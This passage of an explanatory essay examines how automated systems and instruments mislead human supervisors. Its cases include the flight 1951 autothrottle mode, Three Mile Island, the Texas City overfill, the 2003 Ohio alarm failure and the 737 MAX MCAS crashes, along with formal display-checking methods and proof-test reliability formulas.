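| 10:24:46 | About 1,300 ft, 169 knots | Aircraft joins the glide path, label still RETARD | Label reads MCP SPD |
| 10:25:10 | About 900 ft, 158 knots | Crew extend the flaps fully, levers stay at idle | Levers soon move forward |
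| 10:25:23 | About 750 ft, 144 knots | Speed falls through the selected value | Speed settles near 144 knots |
| 10:25:38 | 126 knots | Frame round the speed figure turns amber and flashes, nose unusually high | No warning, normal nose position |
| 10:25:47 | About 460 ft, 107 knots | Control column shakes to warn of a stall | No warning |

When the column shook, one pilot pushed the levers forward, but the autothrottle pulled them back. The captain took over, and somebody disconnected the autothrottle with the levers still at idle. Nine seconds after the warning began, the levers were fully forward, but the wings had already stalled and no longer gave enough lift, and the aircraft was too low to recover.

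### Telling the two slowdowns apart

For more than a minute, the slowdown the crew wanted looked almost the same as the one the fault caused. Sidney Dekker, who studied the crew's situation for the Board, identifies only two signs of trouble from that period: the word RETARD and the disagreement between the two radio heights. His *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) explains why neither helped much.

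RETARD can mean either of two modes. In an ordinary descent, it means the autothrottle is bringing the levers to idle. The label then normally changes to ARM, a mode in which the autothrottle still guards against low speed and the pilots can move the levers themselves. In the landing mode, RETARD stays on the display, the low-speed protection is off, and the levers return to idle if a pilot pushes them forward and lets go. To detect the fault from the label, a pilot had to remember that the autothrottle should show MCP SPD when the autopilot is in vertical speed mode. Dekker thinks a first officer on his seventeenth flight in the type was unlikely to recall this readily. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737, so inexperience is a weaker explanation for him.

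The crew knew the radio altimeter was faulty. The captain had said "radio altimeter" during the descent, after a false landing gear warning, and the third pilot mentioned the failure again after RETARD appeared. But they did not know which systems relied on it. Pilots' manuals and training did not mention that the autothrottle used the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying, so a crew could reasonably conclude that using the right autopilot made the fault harmless.

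Later, the main clue was that the levers did not move forward, as they should have, shortly after the crew extended the flaps fully. Dekker argues that people are very poor at noticing when something fails to happen, especially when everything so far has gone as expected. The Board accepts this for about the first 75 seconds of the descent but says it is unclear why nobody noticed the falling speed in the last 25 seconds. Two of the pilots were then busy with the landing checklist, and the third was passing messages to and from the cabin.

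They also disagree about the remedy. Dekker objects that a single bad altimeter could still cause the same sequence even if pilots are told to watch more closely. The Board points to the airline's rule that a crew must abandon a landing in such weather if the approach is not stable by 1,000 feet. Under that rule, idle thrust and an unfinished checklist were each enough to require another attempt, so the crew could have escaped without recognising the failure, though neither Dekker nor the Board spells this out.

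In 2004 Boeing reviewed two earlier cases in which negative radio heights had started the landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded that pilots had enough warnings to recognise the problem and step in. That conclusion had some basis, since the accident aircraft had entered the mode on two recent flights and landed safely. On a normal approach, idle thrust looks wrong to the crew, but such signs were much weaker on an approach from above.

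From 2006, new 737s had software that compared the two altimeters and was meant to block the landing mode if their readings differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, had an autothrottle that could not use it. Tests after the accident showed that even the new software did not always prevent the mode from starting.

### A formal check for ambiguous displays

Designers can look for ambiguous labels like RETARD before an aircraft flies. In *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, Degani and Heymann propose a method that compares the machine model, the user model, the interface and the task. The machine model lists every state of the controller and every event that changes its state. The user model is the simpler account that pilots learn from training and manuals. The interface determines which states look different to pilots, and the task determines which differences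 between states matter. Degani and Heymann report that more than 80% of the code in an automatic flight control system consists of logical statements, so lists of states and transitions describe such systems well.

Take an invented autopilot with a single button, HOLD, that is supposed to stop a climb. It has four states but only two labels.

| State | Label | Effect of pressing HOLD | Automatic change |
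|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Climbing, target far off | CLIMB | Levels off at once (to state 3) | To state 2 as the target nears |
| 2. Climbing, target near | CLIMB | None, the climb continues | To state 3 at the target |
| 3. Level, computer A in control | HOLD | None | To state 4 at intervals |
| 4. Level, computer B in control | HOLD | None | To state 3 at intervals |

State 1 changes to state 2 at a point that depends on the rate of climb and that the display does not show. Pilots learn a two-state user model in which pressing HOLD during a climb levels the aircraft.

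Write D(s) for the label shown in state s, and B(s, a) for the behaviour that follows input a. Two states conflict if

D(s₁) = D(s₂) but B(s₁, a) ≠ B(s₂, a)

for some input a, and the difference matters to the task. States 3 and 4 share a label and respond identically, so the pilot can safely ignore which computer is in control. States 1 and 2 also share a label, but the same button press levels the aircraft in one and does nothing in the other.

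A pilot might still tell two such states apart by remembering what happened earlier, so a fuller check runs the machine model and the user model side by side. Both start in a climb. The machine then moves from state 1 to state 2, but the label doesn't change, so the user model stays at "climbing". When the pilot presses HOLD, the user model moves to "level" while the machine remains in state 2, and the check has found a mismatch. In flight, a crew cleared to 10,000 feet might suddenly have to stop at 9,200 and press HOLD, but the aircraft would keep climbing to 10,000.

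Fixing this requires either telling pilots about state 2 and giving it its own label, or a redesign in which HOLD always levels the aircraft. Without the label, pilots would know that the button sometimes fails but not when. A label without an explanation would not help either.

Degani and Heymann found such a conflict in a real autopilot. Suppose an aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet and the autopilot enters capture mode at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, air traffic control tells the crew to go back down. If they enter 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends to it, but if they enter 6,000, the autopilot abandons the capture and the aircraft keeps climbing indefinitely. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the altitude where capture began, and the display does not show that altitude in advance or keep it afterwards. In an incident reported to NASA, a crew near 26,500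 feet entered 24,000 and kept climbing to 28,500 feet before air traffic control asked for their altitude.

According to Degani and Heymann, almost no pilots knew of the hidden condition. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, later gave airline pilots written descriptions of five events in which a properly working system had surprised a crew, and asked for the causes. For a similar altitude capture event, 49% of 89 pilots gave explanations that were all acceptable. The figure was 83% for an aircraft that overshot the runway's centre line after a sharp turn, a mistake that a pilot flying by hand could also make. It was 21% for a programmed descent that missed its altitude limits. Flying experience made no measurable difference. The 49% probably overstates how many pilots could have predicted the aircraft's behaviour, because they had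 plenty of time, already knew the outcome, and could get credit for naming a correct cause without explaining how it worked.

A computer check can also cover far more combinations than people could try in a simulator. Rosenkrans describes how NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins analyzed a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance. They found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, unintended side effects and missing feedback about the current mode.

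The method would very likely flag the two meanings of RETARD. It would not reveal that an altimeter can read −8 feet at 2,000 feet unless the designers had included that fault in the machine model. It also assumes that the crew has seen a label once it is displayed. A design can pass every comparison and still fail when a tired crew doesn't look at the label, or when a crew reads it but doesn't think about what it implies.

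### How often pilots notice a mode change

The Dutch Safety Board drew partly on research by Randall Mumaw, Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens to explain why the crew may have missed RETARD. The researchers had 20 experienced airline pilots fly a one-hour scenario in a full Boeing 747-400 simulator, with several events chosen to challenge their understanding of the automation. They tracked the pilots' eye movements, recorded their actions and assessed what they knew about the modes.

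The pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that a pilot can look at an indication without understanding it, and can also know something without having looked. Eye-tracking data on which labels pilots looked at therefore does not measure how many they understood.

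Boeing's research, as quoted by Rosenkrans, found that pilots missed 30 to 40% of mode changes despite the green box. The pilots probably expected many of those changes and had no need to check them, so the figure is not a rate of dangerous errors. In a 1995 simulator experiment, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not asked for, each shown with its normal label, and 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

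High workload seems to make the problem worse. Dekker cites a study of 19 flights in which crews failed to announce 15% of mode changes aloud overall, but 21 of 40 in the busiest periods, while their radio calls to air traffic control did not get worse. A pilot may see a change and say nothing, so the count is a better measure of how crews rank their tasks than of what they notice.

Pilots have some reason to rank the mode labels low, since speed and altitude show directly whether the flight is going well in any mode. But a pilot who relies on speed and altitude learns of a wrong mode only after it has changed one of them unexpectedly. On flight 1951 that took more than a minute, and by then the aircraft had little height left.

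### Wrong, strong and silent

Dekker and David Woods, who has studied automation surprises since the early 1990s, see these cases as examples of a general danger that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about in 1950, that of literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot detect whether its model matches the real world, so an action that is right for the modelled world may be harmful in the real one.

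"Wrong, Strong, and Silent", by Sidney Dekker and David Woods, argues that automation becomes dangerous when it has all three of these qualities. Strong automation has the authority to act without asking, and silent automation shows little of its current set-up or what it will do next. Dekker and Woods add that it is often difficult to redirect. Their main example is the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which a controller repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. They want designers to treat this kind of misbehaviour as a top-level hazard in every risk analysis, and complain that companies instead repair one case at a time and maintain that the automation itself did not fail.

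The autothrottle on flight 1951 fits the description well. It acted on a wrong height reading and was strong enough to undo a pilot's push on the levers. It was also nearly silent, because the word RETARD was the only odd indication on that approach that came from its mode. The others, such as a warning light for the speed brakes, came from the altimeter fault and gave the crew no information about thrust.

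As a theory, though, the thesis is hard to test. Each of its terms is a matter of degree, and investigators usually apply them after an accident, when they know what the controller got wrong and which sign would have mattered. By then, almost any display seems to have given too little warning. Investigators could compare accidents with successful recoveries, but few recoveries are recorded. The accident aircraft had produced 148 false radio heights in ten months, and its pilots reported only a few. On the two earlier flights where the landing mode started too soon, the autothrottle was just as wrong and just as strong, and the display showed the same label, but nothing serious followed. The three properties therefore cannot by themselves predict which crews will fail to catch the problem in time.

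A fair test would give crews the same false reading and separately vary how much authority the controller has, how much it displays, and whether its first actions match what the crew wanted. The accident suggests that this match matters a great deal, and none of the three adjectives describes it. Some of the systemic failures that the Halden group stages could form part of this test.

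## Instruments that show normal readings during a failure

An instrument can be wrong while showing a normal value, which gives its users less warning than the crew of flight 1951 had, since they knew that their radio altimeter was faulty. The instrument may display the command sent to a machine instead of what the machine did, stick at one position, be pushed beyond its range, or keep showing old data after new data stop arriving. An alarm system can also stop working, which leaves the control room as quiet as it is when nothing is wrong.

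In each case, the display looks the same in two different states, and the supervisor needs a second reading to tell them apart. Operators at Three Mile Island, at Texas City and in an Ohio control room in 2003 had a second reading available but had reasons for discounting it.

### A light wired to the command

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, as it should have. The reactor shut down, the pressure fell, and the control system signalled the valve to close, but it stuck open. Its indicator light in the control room went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut.

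The light showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open. The plant had installed it after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, to reveal whether that happened again. But the light was accurate only when the valve obeyed its signal. Because the valve did so during months of normal running, nobody had a reason to distrust the light.

A thermometer on the drain pipe beyond the valve reached 285 °F (141 °C), above the 200 °F that one of the plant's emergency procedures gave as the sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, and the operators were used to readings near 200 °F. The shift supervisor also expected the pipe to stay hot for a while because the valve had just opened. That was reasonable for the first few minutes, but less so the longer the pipe stayed hot. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water would also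 have helped, but they were on a panel behind the main one, out of the operators' sight.

Falling pressure in the cooling system also pointed to a leak, but the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure. The gauge was accurate, but steam was forming in the reactor and escaping through the top of the pressurizer, so a high level there no longer meant that the reactor was full. No instrument measured the water in the reactor itself. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the pressurizer, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. Nobody closed a backup valve in the same line until two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began, and about half of the reactor core melted.

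### A level gauge under 150 feet of liquid

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot tower that separated light from heavy hydrocarbons. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), they filled it for more than three hours without removing any liquid. The tower's level transmitter covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet, and the night crew had already filled the tower above that span. During the day shift, the level reading fell as the tower continued to fill.

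| Time | Displayed level | Height this stood for | True height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift, end of filling | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The transmitter worked by buoyancy. As liquid rises around a partly submerged float, the upward force on the float grows, and the instrument converts that force into a level. Once the float is fully submerged, adding more liquid doesn't change the force, which then depends only on the liquid's density. The operators were heating the tower, and hot liquid is less dense, so the force fell. If the reading followed density alone, the drop from 97% at the restart to 78% means that the liquid around the float became about a fifth less dense. Technicians had also not calibrated the instrument for this liquid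 at its operating temperature, which is why it read below 100% in the first place.

The level reading declined slowly, as the board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, expected it to while the tower warmed up. He had watched levels drop in earlier startups, and he believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range. A needle stuck at the top of its scale might have worried somebody.

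Several other signs disagreed:

- An alarm set at 72% had been on since 3:09 a.m. Crews routinely filled the tower past it to protect the furnace from running dry, and had spent more than 50 hours in that alarm over 19 startups.
- At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower reached 33 psi. The crew put this down to overheating at the bottom, which had happened before.
- Liquid was flowing in at about 20,000 barrels a day, and the valve that should have let it out was shut. The inflow and outflow were on separate screens, and the outflow meter wrongly showed about 4,100 barrels a day.

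The flows were enough to calculate the true level. The tower held roughly 910 gallons per foot, so 20,000 barrels a day with nothing leaving would raise the liquid by about 38 feet an hour. From the restart at 9:51 until 11:16, it would have risen 54 feet. Adding the 13 feet already there gives 67 feet, the same as the investigators' figure. But the startup procedure did not tell the operator to do this calculation or explain how.

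A second alarm, independent of the transmitter, should have sounded at about 78%, but worn and misaligned parts had jammed it. Nobody in the control room knew its set-point, so nobody realised it should have sounded during the night, and the board operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. A glass gauge on the side of the tower had been too dirty to read for years.

At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower, the relief valves opened, and the tower emptied into a drum. The drum's high-level alarm had a damaged float and also failed to sound. The board operator noticed that the alarm had not sounded and continued to treat the problem as trapped gas. Six minutes later the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

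The transmitter's false readings would probably have done less harm if the outlet valve had been on automatic with a target of 50%, as the startup procedure called for. Every false reading that day was above 50%, so the controller would have kept the valve open to drain the tower. The operator had instead closed the valve by hand, partly because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full.

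Operators had reported before the startup that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors had put off the repair until afterwards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed deficiencies "at all levels of the BP Corporation" for the disaster.

### An afternoon without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a power cut that began in northern Ohio spread through eight US states and into Canada, and about 50 million people lost electricity. The local utility, FirstEnergy, monitored its grid with a computer system that sounded an alarm and displayed a message when equipment changed state or passed a limit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that the alarm program stalled on a single alarm shortly after 14:14. New data then accumulated and overflowed the program's memory.

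The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring grid operators. FirstEnergy's own operators could have found the same measurements by searching through their screens, but they relied on alarms to know when to look. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected without triggering an alarm in the control room, and each disconnection pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

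Some of the displays were showing old data. The server running the alarm program failed at 14:41, and a standby machine took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds then took up to 59 seconds. On the wall charts the paper kept moving, but the pens drew a straight line at the last valid measurement. The load on a power line fluctuates, so a perfectly straight trace was abnormal, but the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

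Other people noticed the grid's problems. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected five minutes earlier. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as either wrong or irrelevant to his system. Calls from a nuclear plant, another FirstEnergy control centre and two regional grid coordinators had little more effect. The operators were checking what callers told them against the alarm system, which had failed, and they gave it more weight than several working sources.

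FirstEnergy's computer staff knew from automatic pages that the servers had failed, but they did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and considered the problem solved because its diagnostics showed that every program was running. The alarm program was running but still frozen, so it produced no alarms. Like the light at Three Mile Island, the diagnostics confirmed only that the machine had received its instructions. The computer staff did not learn that the alarms were missing until an operator told them at 15:42.

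The utility could have set up the system to warn operators if the alarm function failed, but had not. Such a warning has to come from outside the alarm program, for instance from a second program that checks for a regular test message and alerts them when none arrives.

Sources disagree about how much the software contributed to the blackout. The Register (2004) reported that the final investigation listed the "silent failure" of the alarm function among the direct causes. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American Electric Reliability Council, the industry's standards body, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and points instead to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. Some evidence supports this view, since the alarm program had failed before and the computer staff never warned the operators. But an explanation based on people's decisions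 must also include the information they had. For over an hour, the operators assumed that no alarms meant no trouble, and they made their decisions accordingly.

### Safety functions that fail while idle

FirstEnergy's alarm program was in constant use, so its failure left clues within minutes. But many safety functions aren't needed for years. A valve that should cut off the fuel when a boiler's pressure gets too high normally stands open. If it seizes open, it looks the same and the plant runs just as well. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and the jammed backup alarm at Texas City was another example.

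Operating staff can find such a failure only by making the function act, which is called a proof test. Between tests, the chance that the function has failed keeps growing. If dangerous undetected failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability that one has occurred within t hours of a good test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. Averaging this over the test interval T gives the average probability of failure on demand, or PFD:

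PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT / 2

The factor is one half because a failure is equally likely to happen early or late in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

Suppose a function has a dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 57 years, and is tested every year (8,760 hours). The average probability that it will fail when needed is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088, or about 1 in 114. The probability rises from near zero just after a test to about 0.0175 just before the next. If the plant needs the function once in ten years, the expected rate of such failures is about one in 1,100 years.

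| Test interval | Average PFD | Fails about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.044 | 23 demands |
| 1 year | 0.0088 | 114 demands |
| 6 months | 0.0044 | 228 demands |
| 3 months | 0.0022 | 457 demands |
| 1 month | 0.00073 | 1,370 demands |

Halving the test interval doubles the number of tests, but it halves the risk only if the formula's assumptions hold. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British workplace safety regulator HSE, requires that repairs take little time compared with the test interval, and that demands on the system come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the tests. Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* lists a constant failure rate among the assumptions behind the international standard for electronic safety systems. That assumption excludes parts that wear with age. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*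 adds that both the test and the repair must be perfect.

The assumption of a perfect test is the hardest of these to justify. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls it overly optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test may require deliberately upsetting a running process, which can be impractical or dangerous. Technicians at Texas City often tested the drum's high-level alarm by pushing its float up with a rod. This showed that the switch worked when the float moved, but no number of repetitions could show whether the damaged float would rise in liquid.

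Suppose a test finds only a fraction C of the hidden failures, and the rest remain until somebody replaces the equipment after a lifetime L. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), from a maker of industrial control systems, gives the formula for this case:

PFD ≈ C λT / 2 + (1 − C) λL / 2

With the same failure rate, a test that finds 90% of failures and a lifetime of 15 years, yearly testing gives a risk of about 0.021, more than twice the earlier figure. Monthly testing reduces the risk by only a third, to 0.014, because most of what remains comes from failures that the test can't find, so improving the test would help more than running it more often.

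Tests can also disable the function they check. At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically when the main pumps stopped, but no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes because two valves were shut. Somebody had probably left them closed after a test about two days earlier. If one test in 500 leaves a function disabled until the next test, this adds 0.002 to the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), however often the tests are done. With monthly tests, ordinary failures add less, 0.00073.

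Plants often install two devices, either of which can do the job alone. If their failures were independent, two of the devices in the example, tested perfectly once a year, would both be dead only about once in 10,000 demands. But some causes disable both at once, such as a wrong calibration or neglected maintenance. With β as the share of failures that the two devices have in common, Yokogawa's formula for the pair becomes, for perfect tests:

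PFD ≈ (1 − β)² (λT)² / 3 + β λT / 2

When β is 10%, the result is 0.00096, or about one failure in 1,000 demands. Shared failures account for over 90% of it. At Texas City, the transmitter, the backup alarm and the glass gauge were all in poor repair at the same time. An earlier safety review had cited the transmitter and the alarm as reasons for concluding that the tower could not credibly overfill.

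## One fault that sets off many alarms

FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms and assumed the silence meant that nothing was wrong. A fault can also set off many alarms at once, when several systems depend on the same measurement. The supervisor then knows immediately that something is wrong, but diagnosing the fault is hard because the alarms describe only its effects.

Suppose a plant uses the thermometer in a heated tank for three purposes. The controller uses it to set the steam valve, a high-temperature alarm depends on it, and the level gauge uses it to correct for the liquid's density. If the thermometer suddenly reads 30 degrees too high, the temperature alarm sounds, the level reading shifts until it disagrees with a second gauge, and the controller shuts off the steam. The tank then actually cools, the liquid thickens, and a pump downstream overloads. The operator now has alarms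 for high temperature, a level mismatch and an overloaded pump. The temperature alarm is false, although the pump really is overloaded, and each alarm has a plausible explanation of its own and probably its own procedure. Because each alarm compares one value with one limit, nothing in the plant identifies the thermometer as the common cause.

### The 737 MAX and a false angle of attack

Much the same happened on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The bad measurement was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. The aircraft has a sensor for it on each side, and on both flights the left one read far too high.

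A new controller, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), also used the reading. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots call such movements trimming, because they normally use them to relieve a steady force on the control column.

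The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original logic. MCAS acted when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle was above a threshold. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle stayed too high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

The false angle also reached the stall warning and the computers that calculate speed and altitude, so the pilots faced several different symptoms.

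| Sign in the cockpit | What it suggests by itself | How the false angle produced it |
|---|---|---|
| The captain's control column shakes (the "stick shaker") | The wing is about to stall | The left stall warning uses the false angle |
| IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE: the two pilots' displays show different speeds and altitudes | A faulty air-pressure probe | The left computer uses the angle to correct its pressure readings |
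| FEEL DIFF PRESS light | A hydraulic fault | The system that makes the column heavier near a stall responds on one side |
| The stabiliser moves nose-down | A trim motor that will not stop | MCAS responds to an apparent approach to a stall |

An AOA DISAGREE message would have pointed to the sensors. It was not available on the first aircraft to crash, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

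### The crew that stopped the trim

The first crew to face this combination landed safely. On 28 October 2018, technicians in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement had a bias of 21°, which the installation test did not reveal. The aircraft then flew to Jakarta with the captain's control column shaking the whole way.

Once the flaps were up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back, and it moved again. After several rounds they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used two cut-out switches to disconnect the trim motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew went through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitude readings and a runaway stabiliser, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

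By switching the motor off, on and off again, the captain learned which machine to disable. That was enough for him to fly the aircraft home, though the test could not reveal the bad sensor or the existence of MCAS, which neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned.

After landing, he reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and the FEEL DIFF PRESS light. According to FlightGlobal's account of the inquiry, he left out the shaking column because he believed it was a symptom of the other problems, and he did not mention the runaway trim or the cut-out switches. The crew had also put the switches back to normal, so the engineers did not find them in an unusual position. To fix the faults he did report, the engineers would have had to follow the steps for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors, but no message directed them to those steps.

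### Lion Air 610

The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air Flight 610, with a different crew and 189 people on board. According to KNKT's analysis of the flight recorders, the captain's column began to shake at 06:20:35 local time, as the nose wheel left the runway. Over the next two minutes, the crew also received a brief take-off configuration warning, an automatic brake light, the two disagreement messages and a spoken warning about their bank angle. All six alerts came before MCAS first activated.

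The first officer asked air traffic control what altitude the radar showed. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed but got no response. They agreed to retract the flaps, as is normal after take-off. They did not know that this allowed MCAS to start.

At 06:22:33 the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The aircraft lost about 600 feet, descending at up to 3,570 feet a minute. The captain trimmed back and called for the flaps to be extended again, which kept MCAS from restarting. A voice then warned of low airspeed while the displays showed more than 300 knots. On the captain's display, the band marking unsafely low speeds grew until it met the band marking unsafely high speeds.

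A second call for the airspeed checklist came at 06:24:05. The first officer had trouble finding it and began reading 72 seconds later. While he read, the flaps reached the fully retracted position again, with no recorded discussion. From then on, MCAS started 21 times in just over five minutes, about every 16 seconds on average, and ran for one to seven seconds at a time. Each time, the captain trimmed the nose back up. Over the same five minutes, air traffic control gave the crew seven heading instructions.

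The captain never mentioned the trimming. Barshi and colleagues suggest that the first officer may not have known about it, and that the captain himself may not have been fully aware of it, since the shaking of the column could have kept him from feeling the forward force. Nobody can verify either suggestion from the recordings. If the first officer didn't know, the captain masked the fault from him by correcting for it well, as an autopilot does with a pilot.

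When the captain asked the first officer to take over at 06:30:48, the aircraft was in trim, so the column would have felt normal. The stabiliser was at 5.4 on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down.

| MCAS starts | Nose-down trim by MCAS | Stabiliser setting reached | Nose-up trim by the first officer afterwards | His pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s | Not given |
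| 06:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 | 5 s | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 06:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 06:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s | 93 lb (42 kg) |

MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for ten. He was also pulling hard on the column, which raises the nose only while the pilot holds it and does not move the stabiliser back. He pulled with more than 75 pounds of force, the limit that certification rules set for a two-handed pull for short periods in testing. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, answered that it was okay. The recordings end at 06:31, with the aircraft diving at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

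### A runaway that kept stopping

Boeing had expected pilots to recognise unwanted MCAS trim as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for. The drill is to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, set the cut-out switches and trim by hand. But according to the NTSB, Boeing's reasoning was about "continuous" unintended trim. On Lion Air 610 the trim stopped whenever the captain pressed his thumb switch, and it stayed off for five seconds after he let go. Because the motor responded to the switch every time, it did not look out of control. To recognise a runaway stabiliser, a pilot would have to remember the last several interruptions and see them as one event.

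The movement also resembled normal operation. Every 737 has a speed trim system, which moves the stabiliser by itself while a pilot flies by hand, and Boeing built MCAS as an extension of it. Both systems turn the same trim wheels beside the pilots' knees, so it is normal for a wheel to turn by itself.

In the Lion Air recordings, the stabiliser moved nose-down automatically seven more times in under a minute after the first MCAS activation, while the flaps were out. Most of these movements lasted a second or two. MCAS could not act with the flaps out, so the source was presumably speed trim. Within a few minutes, the captain had felt two systems move the same surface in the same direction, both in short bursts. The captain of the previous day's flight seems to have confused the two. In a safety report to the airline, which KNKT reproduced in its preliminary report, he wrote that the speed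 trim system was running in the wrong direction and that he suspected the difference in speed readings was the cause. This is one pilot's interpretation, but he handled the fault better than the other pilots who faced it.

A pilot might hope to tell the two apart by pulling on the column. *Models of Human-Automation Systems* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues, 2024) compares the trim systems of the MAX and its predecessor, using the kind of state model that revealed the hidden altitude in the autopilot's capture mode. A switch under the cockpit floor of a 737 stops the trim motor when a pilot moves the column against the trim. On the older aircraft, the switch worked no matter what had started the motor. MCAS had to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling back, because that is how an aircraft usually gets to a high angle of attack. Boeing therefore disabled the switch for that case.

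| What started the motor | Nose-down trim, pilot pulls back | Nose-up trim, pilot pushes forward |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's thumb switch | Motor stops | Motor stops |
| Autopilot | Motor stops | Motor stops |
| Speed trim | Motor stops | Motor stops |
| MCAS | Motor keeps running | Motor stops |

Nothing in the cockpit showed which system was trimming, so a pilot could not predict whether pulling the column would stop the motor. A label could have solved this problem, but Barshi and colleagues point out that it would not have fixed the second oddity in the table, which is that the column works in one direction but not always in the other. Pilots who had learned on the older model had good reason to expect it to work in both.

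The model also shows a hazard that grows with time. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second and could activate any number of times. An uninterrupted ten-second activation moved it 2.7 degrees, and a second would add another 2.7 unless someone trimmed back in between. Once the stabiliser had moved far enough, the pilots could not counteract it with the column or the hand-turned trim wheel, and no alert marked that point.

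Barshi and colleagues' analysis, written after the accidents, cannot establish how much the disabled switch contributed. The Lion Air captain kept control for as long as he did by using the thumb switch, which still worked against MCAS. The disabled switch under the floor probably mattered more to the first officer, who pulled hard and trimmed little, because on the older aircraft his pull would have stopped the motor.

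### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The second crew's experience suggests that pilots needed more than knowledge of MCAS. On 7 November 2018 the FAA had issued an emergency directive listing the signs of a false angle of attack and telling pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. Barshi and colleagues note that the Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had refreshed their training in how to disable it.

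Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5°, about 59° more than the right sensor's, according to the NTSB's account, which draws on Ethiopia's preliminary report. The captain's column shook, the speeds and altitudes disagreed, and a general caution light came on. Fear of Landing's *What happened on Ethiopian flight 302* reports that the first officer also called out a caution about the anti-ice system. This gave the crew another symptom that seemed to have its own cause.

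After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. The captain reversed part of that movement. When MCAS activated again, he reversed all of the new movement, but part of the first remained. The pilots then discussed the cut-out switches and apparently set them. They had identified the right remedy after two activations, while the crew from Denpasar needed several.

The cut-out switches disconnected the thumb switches along with MCAS, so the crew could no longer use the motor to remove the remaining nose-down trim and had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorder shows two short nose-up trim movements about half a minute before the impact. The thumb switches produce movements of this kind, which suggests that somebody had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed nose-down again and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

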